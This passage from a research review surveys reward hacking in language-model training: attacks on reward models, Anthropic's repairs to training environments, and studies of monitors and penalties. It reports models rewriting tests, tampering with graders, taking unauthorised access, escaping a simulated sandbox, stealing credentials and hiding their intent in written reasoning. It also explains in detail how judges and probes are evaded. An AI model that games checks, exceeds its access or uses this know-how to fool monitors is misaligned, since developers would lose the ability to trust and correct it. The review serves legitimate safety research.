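*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes small, repeated updates to the reward model during optimisation, using information from the policy. An exploit would then have less time to spread than if the reward model were updated only after a full round of new comparisons.

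### Searching for exploits in advance

Iterated RLHF finds a flaw only after a policy has learned to exploit it. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) came closer to the 2016 proposal by training a separate model to attack the reward model. They considered a human judge too expensive, so they used a second reward model instead.

The attacker earns

R₁(y) − λR₂(y),

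where R₁ is the score from the reward model under attack and R₂ is the score from the other one, both on a standard scale. The attacker gets this reward only if R₁ is above what an ordinary answer to the prompt would score. Otherwise it gets a much lower one. The researchers tried values of λ from 8 to 12. With λ = 10, an answer that both models score at 2 earns −18, while an answer that they score at 1 and −2 earns 21. The attacker therefore learns to write answers that the target likes and the other model strongly dislikes.

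The researchers attacked three leading reward models. They counted an attack as successful if the reward model scored the attacker's answer above an ordinary one and a judge disagreed. Four people judged about 50 pairs of answers for each reward model, and two language models judged a larger set.

| Reward model | Success, judged by people | Judged by DeepSeek-R1 | Judged by Llama 405B | Example of what it rewarded |
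|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | Repeating the prompt |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% | Gibberish in the middle of a long text |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% | Leaving out punctuation |

To repair a reward model, the researchers paired each successful attack with an ordinary answer and labelled the ordinary one as better, without asking anyone to compare the two. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attacks no longer worked.

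With 8-billion-parameter models and real preference data, policies trained against the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual. In a separate test with a gold model, the policy's best score was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that quality took longer to decline. The whole process took three times the computation of ordinary RLHF, 672 GPU-hours instead of 224.

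On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the score rose only from 83.3 to 84.0. A developer comparing the two models on that test would have seen almost no difference, although one was much harder to exploit.

The method relies on the two reward models disagreeing, so it misses any flaw they share. Adding more than about 1,000 attacks also made the final policy worse, probably because the attacks were too similar to one another. The attacker was no stronger than the policies it was meant to protect against, since both started from the same model, so its failure to find more exploits is limited evidence that none remained.

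Disagreement between reward models can also be used to adjust the reward. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) optimises a policy against several reward models at once, and one version lowers the reward when they disagree. Bukharin and colleagues cite several studies in which such ensembles slowed gaming without preventing it. Their own measurements may explain this. Disagreement had almost no relation to quality among ordinary answers (a correlation of −0.05), so penalising it mostly adds noise. Among the attacker's answers, the correlation was −0.70. Disagreement therefore seems to be better for finding bad answers than for adjusting the reward on every answer.

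Other methods look for flaws inside a single reward model. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) uses the reward model's own scores to guide a search for its failures. *IR$^3$* (2026) tries to split a learned reward into a part that reflects real quality and a part that reflects gaming. Developers can then retrain the policy on only the quality part, subtract the gaming part as a penalty, or cap the amount of gaming and raise the penalty whenever the policy exceeds the cap. All three repairs depend on the split being right. For example, retraining will reinforce any gaming left in the quality part.

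### Repairing training environments at Anthropic

For coding and other agent tasks, the reward usually comes from an environment, which consists of a task, its files and tools, and a grader. A large developer trains on many environments, and any of them may reward cheating. The developer can correct the grader, fix the task or withdraw the environment, which is the equivalent of retraining the reward model.

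According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), the company checks environments before training for exploits and for mismatches between the prompt's instructions and what the grader rewards. During training, monitors read the model's attempts to find problems the checks missed. The checks found many problems, but Anthropic had not measured how many they missed and knew that some flawed environments had passed.

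In its statement of 31 August 2026, Anthropic gives an example from the training of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to a limited group of customers in April. In February, staff noticed the model addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some environments mentioned a reviewer in the prompt, but the habit had spread to tasks that didn't. The model was also gaming a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding too many disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a copy of the model saved before it learned these habits, and changed the environments.

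The rollback fits what Wolf and colleagues found about starting points. Changing the environments alone would have removed the reward for the notes, but the model might have kept writing them. Rolling back loses training time, and developers can do it only if they have saved a copy of the model from before the habit began and can tell when that was.

By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. It had also discovered that some runs were accidentally training on the model's written reasoning. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. Engineers rebuilt the underlying software, and the people responsible for each environment tested and fixed it. Every repaired environment had to pass a new review before returning to training. The company flagged over 10 percent of the environments in its training mix. That figure includes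 broken tasks and configuration errors as well as exploits, so the share models could game was smaller by an unknown amount.

In the summer, Anthropic stopped training in its higher-risk environments for several weeks after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments still needed human review. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also named its training environments as a source of its problems. OpenAI's new monitoring is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes and to pause the activity automatically if they can't resolve the alert in that time.

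A repair can also miss the cause of the gaming, as when developers train a model to avoid one flagged behaviour but leave in place the faulty grader that rewarded it. When Anthropic detects gaming, its policy is to find and patch the cause, such as an incorrect reward or a weakness in the environment. For subtler problems, it builds a small fixed test that recreates the problem, develops a remedy using different data and checks the result with monitors it hasn't trained against. If developers tuned a remedy until the monitor stopped raising alarms, they couldn't tell whether the model had stopped the behaviour or the monitor was now missing it.

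Anthropic also added environments because Mythos Preview, in early internal use, had sometimes given itself more access than it should have or worked around obstacles destructively. The new environments tempt the model to do such things and reward it only for holding back. They don't reward it for completing the task, because rewarding completion could teach it to do the same things less visibly.

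### A model trained on flawed environments

To see what would happen without these repairs, Anthropic trained a large, Opus-class model on 80 real environments with known exploits. In some of these environments, a model had gamed the reward during an actual training run, while in the others reviewers had found the weakness before any model exploited it.

The resulting model went well beyond the cheats it had practised. The researchers put it through simulated security tests, some modelled on that summer's incidents, in which another language model simulated the computer systems. It broke out of the simulated sandbox and attacked the systems of its developer and outside companies. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI*, reports that it also stole credentials and that it carried out the attack to steal an answer key. In other tests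 it was willing to tamper with its own reward function and to give advice on making biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader. It also repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so it could cheat.

The researchers ran the same security simulations on an earlier copy of the model, from before this training, and on several of Anthropic's released models. None misbehaved to the same degree. The comparison with the earlier copy is the strongest evidence, because the two models differ only in the training on flawed environments.

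It is less clear how much gaming a real training run would need to produce a similar model. The researchers chose all 80 environments because models could game them, while a normal run mixes flawed environments with many sound ones. Anthropic calls the experiment a plausible proxy for training without its precautions, but it doesn't show what a run with, say, 5 percent flawed environments would produce. The rest of the mix matters too, because Anthropic found evidence that training environments designed to teach good behaviour can substantially reduce gaming.

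The experiment is relevant to Alex Turner's doubt that real training produces models that pursue reward as a goal. The model strongly pursued high scores and took harmful actions to get them in situations unlike its training tasks. That looks more like reward-seeking than a collection of separate cheating habits, although the researchers had selected environments that favoured reward-seeking.

Anthropic suspects that remaining flaws in its own environments contributed to the summer's incidents. It singles out environments that a model can game and tasks that the model can't solve without cheating, which it has found to be disproportionate sources of bad behaviour. It also blames the set-up of the tests, in which the models were told that they had no internet access when they did.

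### Exploits that nobody notices

Developers can repair a reward only after they detect the exploit. When Anthropic tested a main component of its training monitor on a set of realistic exploits, the component detected about 90 percent of them often enough to raise a serious alarm. The monitor had more trouble with behaviour that looks much like ordinary work from the outside. It did not reliably catch models that completed only the graded part of a task or looked for tasks offering easy points, and it missed a case in which a model stated a wrong answer so confidently that an AI grader accepted it.

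Repeated repair tends to leave behind the exploits that developers can't see. Suppose a model uses each of ten exploits in 1 percent of its attempts, and developers notice and fix nine. Gaming falls from 10 to 1 percent of attempts, and the monitor stops raising alarms. But the tenth exploit still earns full reward, so further training makes it more common. This can happen without the model hiding anything, because the developers removed only the exploits they could see.

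Detection may also be getting harder. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's overview, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), reports that exploits involve more steps and are becoming more complex. It also quotes Thaman's finding that models gave an explicit rationale in their written reasoning in 72 percent of gaming episodes. Reviewers can look for these rationales, but Thaman adds that models often present the exploit as legitimate problem-solving, which a hurried reviewer might accept.

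Human review has been a weak point. Anthropic found that reviewers sometimes dismissed correct alarms as false, which left flawed environments in training for longer. The company is now making alarms harder to dismiss, and has also tried automating part of the repair work. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI agents working on ten alignment failures, including reward gaming, had closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap to a perfect score. The agents also did better than 28 human safety researchers who had up to eight hours each, but the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas as the agents could. Some of this work used a model with only 2 billion parameters, and the agents addressed failures that people had already identified.

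People can also misjudge what they see. The simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object had learned from human judgements, and more judgements from the same camera angle would have reinforced the trick. A person who prefers a flawed answer teaches the reward model to score it higher. Iterated RLHF therefore moves the policy towards what its judges approve of, which differs from what they want when they are deceived. An AI judge is faster but can miss the same errors as the reward model. Llama 405B recognised only 24 percent of the attacks on Llama-Nemotron as successful, while people recognised 83 percent.

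Amodei and colleagues' condition that the checker be more powerful than the learner is hardest to meet for a developer's newest model, because the developer has nothing stronger to check it with. Anthropic says its audits before release gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as that summer's, and that gaming becomes harder to reduce as models advance. Developers can help a weaker checker by giving it the grader's code, the correct answers and more time than the model had. This may be why repairs by weaker models have reduced gaming by stronger ones in some experiments.

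## Penalising what a monitor flags

Repairing an environment takes time, and some graders can't measure exactly what developers want. Developers can instead leave the reward as it is and add a monitor that reads each attempt during training. If the monitor flags an attempt as possible gaming, that attempt loses reward. The model should then learn to avoid the exploit, even though the grader would still accept it.

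The monitor is usually a language-model judge or a probe. A judge reads the attempt, follows a prompt that describes reward gaming, and returns a score. A probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers the model's network computes as it writes and estimates from them whether the model is, for instance, being deceptive. The monitor flags attempts that score above a threshold chosen by the developers. A lower threshold catches more gaming but also flags more honest work.

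A model penalised for being flagged may learn to avoid the flag and keep the exploit. The REALab agent did this when it moved its blocks a little at a time. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) studies when language models do the same.

### Three tasks that a small model learns to game

Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on three tasks. They never told it to game the reward or showed it examples of gaming.

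| Task | What earned reward | How the model gamed it |
|---|---|---|
| Programming problems | 3 points for passing the tests, 0.5 for code that compiles | Its program replaced the test function |
| Medical questions in which the patient suggests a diagnosis, wrong half the time | 1 point for agreeing with a physician's answer, 0.5 for agreeing with a wrong suggestion | It agreed with the patient |
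| One-paragraph biographies | Number of facts (counted double), share of facts that a checker could confirm, and writing quality | It invented facts |

They used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), sampling 16 attempts at each problem and comparing each attempt's reward with the group's average. Training lasted 400 steps, or 200 for the biographies. They repeated every setting ten times, with the training data in a different order each time. On the programming task, they classed a run as gaming if gamed attempts came to outnumber correct ones, or if correct answers almost disappeared.

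Without a monitor, all ten programming runs ended in reward gaming. In the biographies, the score for detail rose from 0.30 to 0.96, while the share of confirmed facts fell from 0.23 to 0.11.

The researchers then added the kind of monitor that a developer might try first, either a judge or a probe. The judge was Qwen3 235B, a much larger model than the one being trained, and its prompt described gaming in general but didn't mention the loophole. The probe was trained on unrelated datasets to recognise deception. On the programming task, a flag subtracted 3 points, as much as the model could earn by passing the tests. Most runs still ended in gaming. With the judge, the model solved slightly more problems than it had before training, and with the probe it solved slightly fewer. In both cases it solved far fewer than a model trained without the loophole.

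### What gaming earns under an imperfect monitor

Part of the explanation is that gaming still paid. On the programming task, a gamed attempt earns 3.5 points if the monitor misses it and 0.5 if the monitor flags it. If a monitor is right 90 percent of the time and makes its mistakes at random, gaming earns on average

0.1 × 3.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.8.

At the point where gaming usually took hold, the model could solve about 35 percent of the problems honestly, so an honest attempt was worth 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 = 1.55 points before any false alarms. Wong and colleagues put its value under the 90 percent monitor at about 1.25. That figure is what results if the monitor wrongly flags one honest attempt in ten, whether or not the attempt solves the problem. The same calculation for other accuracies gives:

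| Monitor's accuracy | Average reward for gaming | Average reward for an honest attempt | Success rate above which honesty pays more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 | 1.25 | 20% |
| 70% | 1.4 | 0.65 | 60% |
| 50% | 2.0 | 0.05 | Never |

With a success rate of 35 percent, honesty earns more reward than gaming only if the monitor is right more than 82.5 percent of the time. A monitor with 50 percent accuracy is no better than chance, so it lowers both rewards by the same amount, and gaming keeps the 1.95-point advantage it would have with no monitor.

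Real monitors flag gamed and honest attempts at different rates. Let r be the share of gamed attempts that the monitor flags, f the share of honest attempts that it flags, s the model's honest success rate, and w the size of the penalty as a multiple of the 3 points for passing. Gaming then earns 3.5 − 3wr, and an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 3s − 3wf, so honesty pays more when

w(r − f) > 1 − s.

With w = 1 and s = 0.35, the monitor has to flag gamed attempts at least 65 percentage points more often than honest ones for honesty to earn as much as gaming. Before training, the judge flagged 67 percent of gamed attempts and 3.5 percent of honest ones, a difference of about 64 points, so gaming and honesty were worth almost the same. The probe flagged 51 percent of gamed attempts and 9.6 percent of honest ones, a difference of about 41 points, so gaming was the better choice before the model had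 learned to evade the probe.

### Random and systematic errors

The other part of the explanation is that the monitors got worse during training. To separate the two effects, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by taking the correct label for each attempt and flipping some labels at random. Simulated monitors with 70 and 90 percent accuracy matched or beat the real judge and probe, which had started training at 86 and 76 percent accuracy respectively. By the calculation above, gaming still earns much more reward than honesty under a 70 percent monitor, so the real monitors must have become much less accurate to do no better.

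Random errors do less harm because they give every gamed attempt the same chance of escaping detection, however the model writes it. No style of gaming earns more reward than another, so the model can't learn to evade the monitor from these errors.

Now suppose that a monitor also misses one gamed attempt in ten, but the missed attempts are exactly those written in one particular style. Gaming in that style earns 3.5 points every time, while gaming in any other style earns 0.5. Training makes the successful style more common, and once the model always uses it, the monitor catches nothing. The average reward for gaming rises from 0.8 to 3.5, although the monitor's accuracy on the original attempts hasn't changed.

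The real monitors had systematic errors of this sort. When the judge was the monitor, gamed attempts came to include more material that made them look like ordinary, well-tested work. One such feature appeared in 5 percent of gamed attempts without a monitor and in 29 percent with the judge. The researchers found these features with an automated search, and each correlated only very weakly with the judge's mistakes, so they are at best part of the explanation.

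The model first exploited mistakes that the probe had made from the start. After gaming became common, the model's internal activity also changed, mostly around the layer that the probe read, so the probe gave lower scores to the same kind of text. Earlier work had suggested that this happens when training has direct access to the probe's workings, but here the model received only an ordinary penalty.

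A monitor's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work. On the programming task, the judges GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B started with almost the same accuracy (85 and 86 percent), but models trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4 percent of the test problems, while those trained against Qwen3 235B solved 12.7 percent. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy. Letting the judge reason before answering helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

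Replacing a judge after the model has learned to evade it may not help much either. In three of the runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43 percent. Accuracy also fell by 30 to 34 percent on the same attempts for three other judges that the model had never trained against.

The researchers had more success with a probe trained on gamed attempts from three earlier, unmonitored runs. When they repeated those runs with the probe as monitor, gaming never became established. The probe also suppressed gaming in seven runs with the data in a new order, but the model's internal activity shifted away from what the probe could detect. To use this method, a developer would have to let a model learn the exploit, build the probe and then train again, which would be very expensive for a large model.

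### How heavy the penalty should be

The inequality above shows why a heavy penalty can make up for a weak monitor. If w = 2, the two flagging rates need to differ by only 32.5 points, so the probe's 41-point gap would be enough. Wong and colleagues found less gaming when the penalty was a larger share of the total reward. When penalties were light or infrequent, evading the monitor was unnecessary because gaming still gave a higher reward overall, even though it was sometimes caught.

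But a heavy penalty also raises the reward for evasion. With w = 2, an attempt that avoids a flag gains 6 points, twice as much as the model earns for solving the problem. The model then learns more about the monitor than about programming. In the runs with probes, as the penalty's share of the reward grew, the model's internal activity shifted further from what the probe could recognise. This correlation was modest (−0.24), compared with −0.65 between the penalty's share and gaming.

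False alarms make this worse. If the monitor wrongly flags an honest but failed attempt at a hard problem, the attempt scores 0.5 − 6 = −5.5 with w = 2. An unflagged answer that makes no attempt scores 0 or 0.5. In the heaviest setting, where the penalty also rose in proportion to the probe's score, 40 percent of runs collapsed into useless answers that avoided the monitor's flag without attempting the problem.

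GRPO limits what a larger penalty can add because it divides rewards by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the monitor flags 2 attempts out of 16 and the other 14 all get the same score. The flagged attempts then fall 2.65 standard deviations below average, whether the penalty is 3 points or 30. In a group where some attempts solved the problem and others failed, a larger penalty also shrinks the normalised difference between success and failure, so the model learns less from it.

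The researchers also tried leaving flagged attempts out of the update instead of penalising them. With a probe, this stopped the shift in internal activity, but the model still learned to game by exploiting the probe's existing mistakes. With a judge, it brought no benefit. Even with perfect knowledge of which attempts were gamed, four of the ten runs ended in gaming. An attempt counted as gamed only if it replaced the tests and failed to solve the problem, so attempts that replaced the tests but solved the problem stayed in the training data, and the model learned from them to replace the tests.

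### Easier problems and better monitors

Easier problems reduced gaming with or without a monitor. Before training, the model could solve about 20 percent of the original problems. When the researchers used a set of which it could already solve 49 percent, only 60 percent of unmonitored runs ended in gaming, and gaming began about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of those runs to 800 steps changed little, so the easier problems did more than delay gaming.

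This is because a gamed attempt earns the same 3.5 points as a correct solution. When most of the 16 attempts at a problem solve it honestly, a gamed attempt scores barely above average, so the update hardly reinforces it, but the update reinforces it strongly when the other 15 all fail. With a monitor, a higher success rate s also makes the inequality easier to satisfy. However, developers often train on hard problems, where success rates are low, because models learn the most from them.

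Wong and colleagues applied these findings to the other two tasks. They lowered the monitor's threshold, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, and chose stronger judges. When they used probes, they excluded flagged attempts instead of penalising them. The table compares the results with unmonitored training.

| Task and monitor | Change in gaming, first version | Change in gaming, improved version |
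|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, probe | None | −22.4 points |
| Medical questions, judge | Some reduction | −23.2 points |
| Biographies, probe | None | −9 points |
| Biographies, judge | None | −86.2 points |

On the medical questions, both improved monitors reduced gaming to the level of a model trained without the loophole, with little or no loss of correct answers. But in a test of its threshold, the improved medical probe flagged 48 percent of honest answers, which probably kept much of the honest work out of the training update. The improved judge stopped gaming in the biographies, but the share of confirmed facts reached only 0.32, compared with 0.49 without the loophole. The biography probe caught 68 percent of what it was meant to flag in its training dataset, but only about 30 percent of the gaming that emerged as the model learned.

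The researchers conclude that no monitor fully removed gaming without reducing performance. They tested only one small model and knew exactly what the exploits were, so a developer working with a large model and unknown exploits would probably get worse results.

### When detection is certain

A penalty works much better when the model can't fool the detector. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task around an arithmetic game in which the player combines a set of numbers to reach a target. The model writes its answer in one file, and a program in a second file checks it. The model can edit both files, so it can change the numbers in the puzzle or make the checker accept anything.

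The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to imitate about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. In about 1.2 percent of these, o4-mini had passed by gaming without being asked to. After reinforcement learning with no penalty, the model gamed more than 96 percent of the puzzles. They then repeated the training but reduced the reward for a gamed solution from 1 to 1 − p, where p was 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. An honest solution still earned 1 and a failure earned 0.

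All three penalties brought gaming below 20 percent, and larger penalties worked better. The true reward recovered and kept improving throughout training. On ordinary programming tests, the share of passing solutions that the model had gamed also fell as the penalty rose, from 38 to 15 percent on one set of problems and from 14 to 3 percent on another.

These penalties were so mild that even with p = 0.75, a gamed solution earned 0.25 points more than an honest failure. They could still be enough to favour honesty under the earlier inequality. With perfect detection, r − f = 1, so honesty earns a higher average reward once the success rate exceeds 1 − p, which is 75 percent for the smallest penalty and 25 percent for the largest. The model could reach about 78 percent on this task. On puzzles it couldn't solve, gaming would still have been the best choice.

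Khalifa and colleagues could detect gaming perfectly because a wrong solution in their environment passes only if the model has altered a file it shouldn't have. Comparing the files reveals the change, however the solution is written. A developer who can make that comparison could also restore the original files before grading, which would remove the reward for tampering. Filtering the 1.2 percent of examples that were gamed out of the first stage of training worked better than any penalty, keeping gaming near zero and producing the highest true reward of any condition.

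### When hiding pays

Wong and colleagues had a detector that the model could fool, and Khalifa and colleagues had one that it couldn't. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, gives a mathematical model of the cases in between, with tasks that may be impossible. An agent can work honestly, game openly or game in a way that is harder to detect. Success earns 1 point, and a detected attempt loses it. Gaming costs k, hiding it costs a further c, and honest work on a solvable task costs e. The monitor catches open gaming with probability d_O and hidden gaming with probability d_K. If the agent thinks that a task is impossible with probability u, its expected rewards are:

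- honest work: (1 − u)(1 − e);
- open gaming: 1 − d_O − k;
- hidden gaming: 1 − d_K − k − c.

The penalty makes hidden gaming more attractive than open gaming whenever d_O − d_K > c, that is, when hiding avoids enough punishment to outweigh its drawbacks.

With the illustrative values d_O = 0.9, d_K = 0.3, k = c = 0.05 and e = 0.2, open gaming earns 0.05 and hidden gaming earns 0.6. On a task the agent is sure it can solve, honest work earns 0.8, so the penalty deters gaming. Hidden gaming earns more than honest work if the agent thinks there is more than a 25 percent chance that the task is impossible. On a task the agent knows is impossible, honest work earns nothing, so the monitor would have to catch more than 90 percent of hidden gaming to deter it.

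The same penalty can restore honest work on some tasks and produce hidden gaming on others, and the monitor raises fewer alarms in both cases. The penalty may also seem to work for a while, because hidden gaming is rare at first and takes time to spread. In Hochberg's model, hidden gaming that starts out a thousand times rarer than open gaming takes three times as long to overtake it as hidden gaming that starts out ten times rarer.

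Hochberg hasn't tested the model's predictions on a language model, but he did reanalyse 266 published training runs from *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026), which penalised programming models for high scores on a deception probe. The models saw one test for each problem, while other tests stayed hidden. In 119 runs, the trained model ended with a very low probe score, but in 75 of those, its pass rate was over 10 percentage points higher on the visible test than on the full set of tests. A low score on the monitor used in training was therefore weak evidence of sound work, although such a gap can also come from honest mistakes.

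In the same runs, heavier probe penalties produced fewer bad models, although penalties left many bad models undetected. Gaps of more than 30 points appeared in 21 of 29 runs with no penalty, and in 46 of 86, 31 of 90 and 13 of 90 runs as the penalty increased.

### Penalties on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and when they game a task they often state the plan openly. Monitors that read this reasoning can catch gaming that is not visible in the finished work. The stated plan is only evidence of the gaming, so a model penalised for it can stop stating the plan and still use the exploit. In Hochberg's terms, the cost of hiding, c, is close to zero, so almost any penalty on the reasoning will favour hiding.

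*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, published by OpenAI in March 2025, describes the best-known experiment on this kind of penalty. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues trained a reasoning model on programming tasks in which it could change both the program and its tests. The model first learned open forms of gaming, such as rewriting the grading scripts. The researchers then penalised it when a second model, reading its reasoning, caught it gaming. After prolonged training, it still gamed the tasks at a high rate but no longer revealed its intention in its reasoning.

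Early in training, the penalised model was more capable than one trained without the monitor, so a developer who stopped checking then would have concluded that the penalty worked. Baker and colleagues recommend that developers avoid strong training pressure on a model's reasoning, even if performance suffers, because they would otherwise lose their best way of seeing what the model is doing. They call the lost performance a "monitorability tax".

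Developers can also put pressure on a model's reasoning by accident, as Anthropic did in 2026, so even those who have decided against doing so need to check for it. Avoiding direct pressure may not be enough to keep the reasoning revealing, because Wong and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Drori and colleagues in which penalties on a model's outputs also made its reasoning less revealing. Wong and colleagues' own experiments don't test this effect, because they trained Qwen3-4B without written reasoning.

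### Whether reward optimisation favours undetected violations

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that these failures follow from the way developers train agents, and offers this as an explanation of the Hugging Face breach. The argument runs as follows:

1. Developers reward an agent for completing its mission, and penalise it for breaking safety rules only when an imperfect monitor notices.
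2. In some situations, breaking a rule earns more on average than keeping it, even after the penalties.
3. Training then favours agents that treat safety rules as obstacles and not as evidence of what people want.
4. It also favours motivated reasoning, in which the agent finds justifications for what it was going to do anyway, even if the reward doesn't depend on the reasoning.
5. Alignment training may not correct this, because an agent can learn to respect the rules only in situations that resemble that training.
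6. Further training makes the agent better at evading the monitor, and so less safe.

The description of training fits the experiments by Wong and colleagues exactly, but it doesn't fit every developer. OpenAI, for example, says it leaves the reward unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag an attempt, to avoid selecting for concealment. An agent trained that way has no incentive to hide, but it also loses no reward by breaking the rules. In the Hugging Face breach, some of the agents disguised their commands, but Hochberg points out that they discussed this openly in their reasoning, and that the incident doesn't establish that training against a monitor caused the behaviour.

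On the programming task, breaking the rule raised average reward under a 70 percent monitor but not under a 90 percent one. *TAP* (2026), which studies agents that carry out everyday tasks, found that breaking a rule can raise average reward even without a monitor's mistakes. In its experiments, acting on a request without checking first caused harm only in a risky version of the situation, which came up in about 10 percent of attempts. Acting directly saved steps in the other attempts, so agents that did it received more reward on average across all attempts. Training made agents check less, even though every harmful attempt came from acting without checking.

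Economists have long argued that severe punishment can make up for rare inspection. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) extends this argument to AI agents. A court can't fine people more than they own, but a developer can set the penalty in an agent's training as high as it likes. Rare random audits can then deter every type of agent, if the evidence survives attempts to conceal it and the agent can't learn in advance when an audit will come. This is a real objection to Baum, because under these conditions an agent never gains by breaking a rule.

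Those conditions are hard to meet. Hochberg calculates that an extra penalty deters hidden gaming on impossible tasks only if the monitor flags hidden gaming more often than honest work. In one of his examples, the penalty has to exceed 8.7 times the reward. The developer also can't work out the right penalty from the monitor's flags, because it depends on how much gaming the monitor misses. Wong and colleagues used penalties of at most twice the reward for passing the tests, and even at that level some runs collapsed.

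The evidence on whether models come to treat rules as obstacles is mixed. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave models a programming task in which one of the tests contradicted the written specification. Two Claude models followed the specification. The other five changed the test or otherwise gamed the task in 88 percent of attempts, often arguing that the tests were "the source of truth". When the researchers added one sentence stating whether the specification or the tests had priority, the gaming stopped, and in 279 of 280 attempts the agent left the contradictory test failing and reported the conflict.

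The models seem to have resolved an ambiguity in favour of the measured goal, as you would expect of models that have often earned reward by passing tests. If they had regarded the rules purely as obstacles, adding one sentence should not have made so much difference. But this study looked at models in use, with no reward at stake, and clear instructions don't always work, as METR found with o3.

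Baum's claim also doesn't require the agent to care about reward as such, and there is some evidence that reinforcement learning need not make it do so. Apollo Research and OpenAI devised a test of whether such training makes a model care more about what its grader likes. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports that repeating the test on Olmo 3, an open model, showed no such effect, though this is only one attempt on one family of models.

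The claim about motivated reasoning has better support. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) trained models with rewards for behaviour that contradicted a set of written principles. A judge model with access to those principles rated the reasoning on a scale from fully genuine to fully motivated. Motivated reasoning became more common across all the tasks as training went on. This matters because a plausible justification can also persuade a monitor.

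Models can also learn motivated reasoning without reward optimisation. In *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, Koghuashvili (2026) trained three models to imitate the answers of a motivated reasoner, and they became motivated reasoners too. This could happen even when the imitated answers broke no rule. Developers who train a new model on an older one's output may therefore pass on the problem without rewarding it, even if they filter out answers that break the rules.

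The evidence on alignment training is mixed. When MacDiarmid and colleagues gave standard safety training to models that had learned to game their rewards, the models behaved well in conversation but stayed misaligned when working as agents. This is the pattern Baum predicts. But Anthropic's environments for teaching good behaviour reduced gaming, which suggests that alignment training works better when it resembles the work the agent will do.

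Baum's broadest claim, that more training makes agents less safe, holds for only some of the experiments. It fits what happened to OpenAI's penalised reasoning model, but not Countdown-Code, where the penalised model's true reward kept rising, or the unmonitored runs on easier programming problems, where twice as much training changed little. In the runs Hochberg reanalysed, those with heavier penalties had fewer large gaps. The claim seems most likely to hold when a model can fool the monitor and can't earn the reward honestly.

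Baum expects better monitors to help only up to a point, because developers and AI systems would keep adapting to each other. If a system could do enough damage, even one monitoring failure might be unacceptable. The alternative is to reduce what the agent gains by breaking the rules. Gans and Holden recommend this for cases where an agent can erase the evidence, and suggest giving agents credit for stopping. OpenAI is changing its graders to reward a model that correctly identifies a broken task, asks for clarification or stops safely.

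The timing of such rewards may matter. In Hochberg's simulations of a small network, the developer penalised detected gaming and rewarded the agent for reporting that a task was impossible. When the reward began only with the penalty, honest reports often failed to replace hidden gaming, and with one common training algorithm they failed in every run. When the reward was present from the start of training, honest reports replaced hidden gaming in nearly all runs.

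## Using a monitor without letting it set the reward

Penalizing flagged attempts trains a model to evade the monitor, because an attempt that escapes detection gets more reward than one that doesn't. That incentive disappears if flags don't affect the reward, but developers then need another use for them. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) use flags to decide which of the model's parameters each attempt updates. They call this method Gradient Routing Adapter Fine-Tuning (GRAFT).

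### Two sets of parameters

GRAFT freezes the original model and adds two small networks, called adapters, to each of its layers. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the two together add about 0.7 percent. The retain adapter should learn the task, and the forget adapter should learn the gaming. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The model attempts a task with both adapters switched on, and the grader scores the attempt as usual.
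2. A monitor reads the attempt.
3. If the monitor flags the attempt, training updates only the forget adapter. Otherwise it updates both.
4. The model also makes a few attempts in a second environment, called the anchor environment, with the forget adapter switched off. Without these, the retain adapter would never practise working alone.

After training, developers delete the forget adapter and use the rest.

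Flagged attempts update the forget adapter at double strength. Otherwise, the model would learn flagged gaming more slowly than unflagged gaming, and the monitor would be indirectly influencing the reward. GRAFT also excludes flagged attempts from the average it compares the others against. In the earlier example of a training step, this lowers the average from 0.46 to 0.4, so the update no longer pushes the model away from its nine honest attempts.

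One of the paper's toy tasks shows how this differs from a penalty. A small model answers questions such as what colour a banana is, and the right answer earns 1 point. On questions about colour, the grader also gives 0.1 points for each of four unwanted filler words, "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite". The monitor flags the last three but misses "indeed". The penalty for a flag is 10 points.

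| Answer | Flagged? | Reward with penalty | Reward with GRAFT | Adapters that GRAFT updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A banana is yellow. | No | 1.0 | 1.0 | Both |
| A banana is actually yellow. | Yes | −8.9 | 1.1 | Forget only |
| A banana is indeed yellow. | No | 1.1 | 1.1 | Both |

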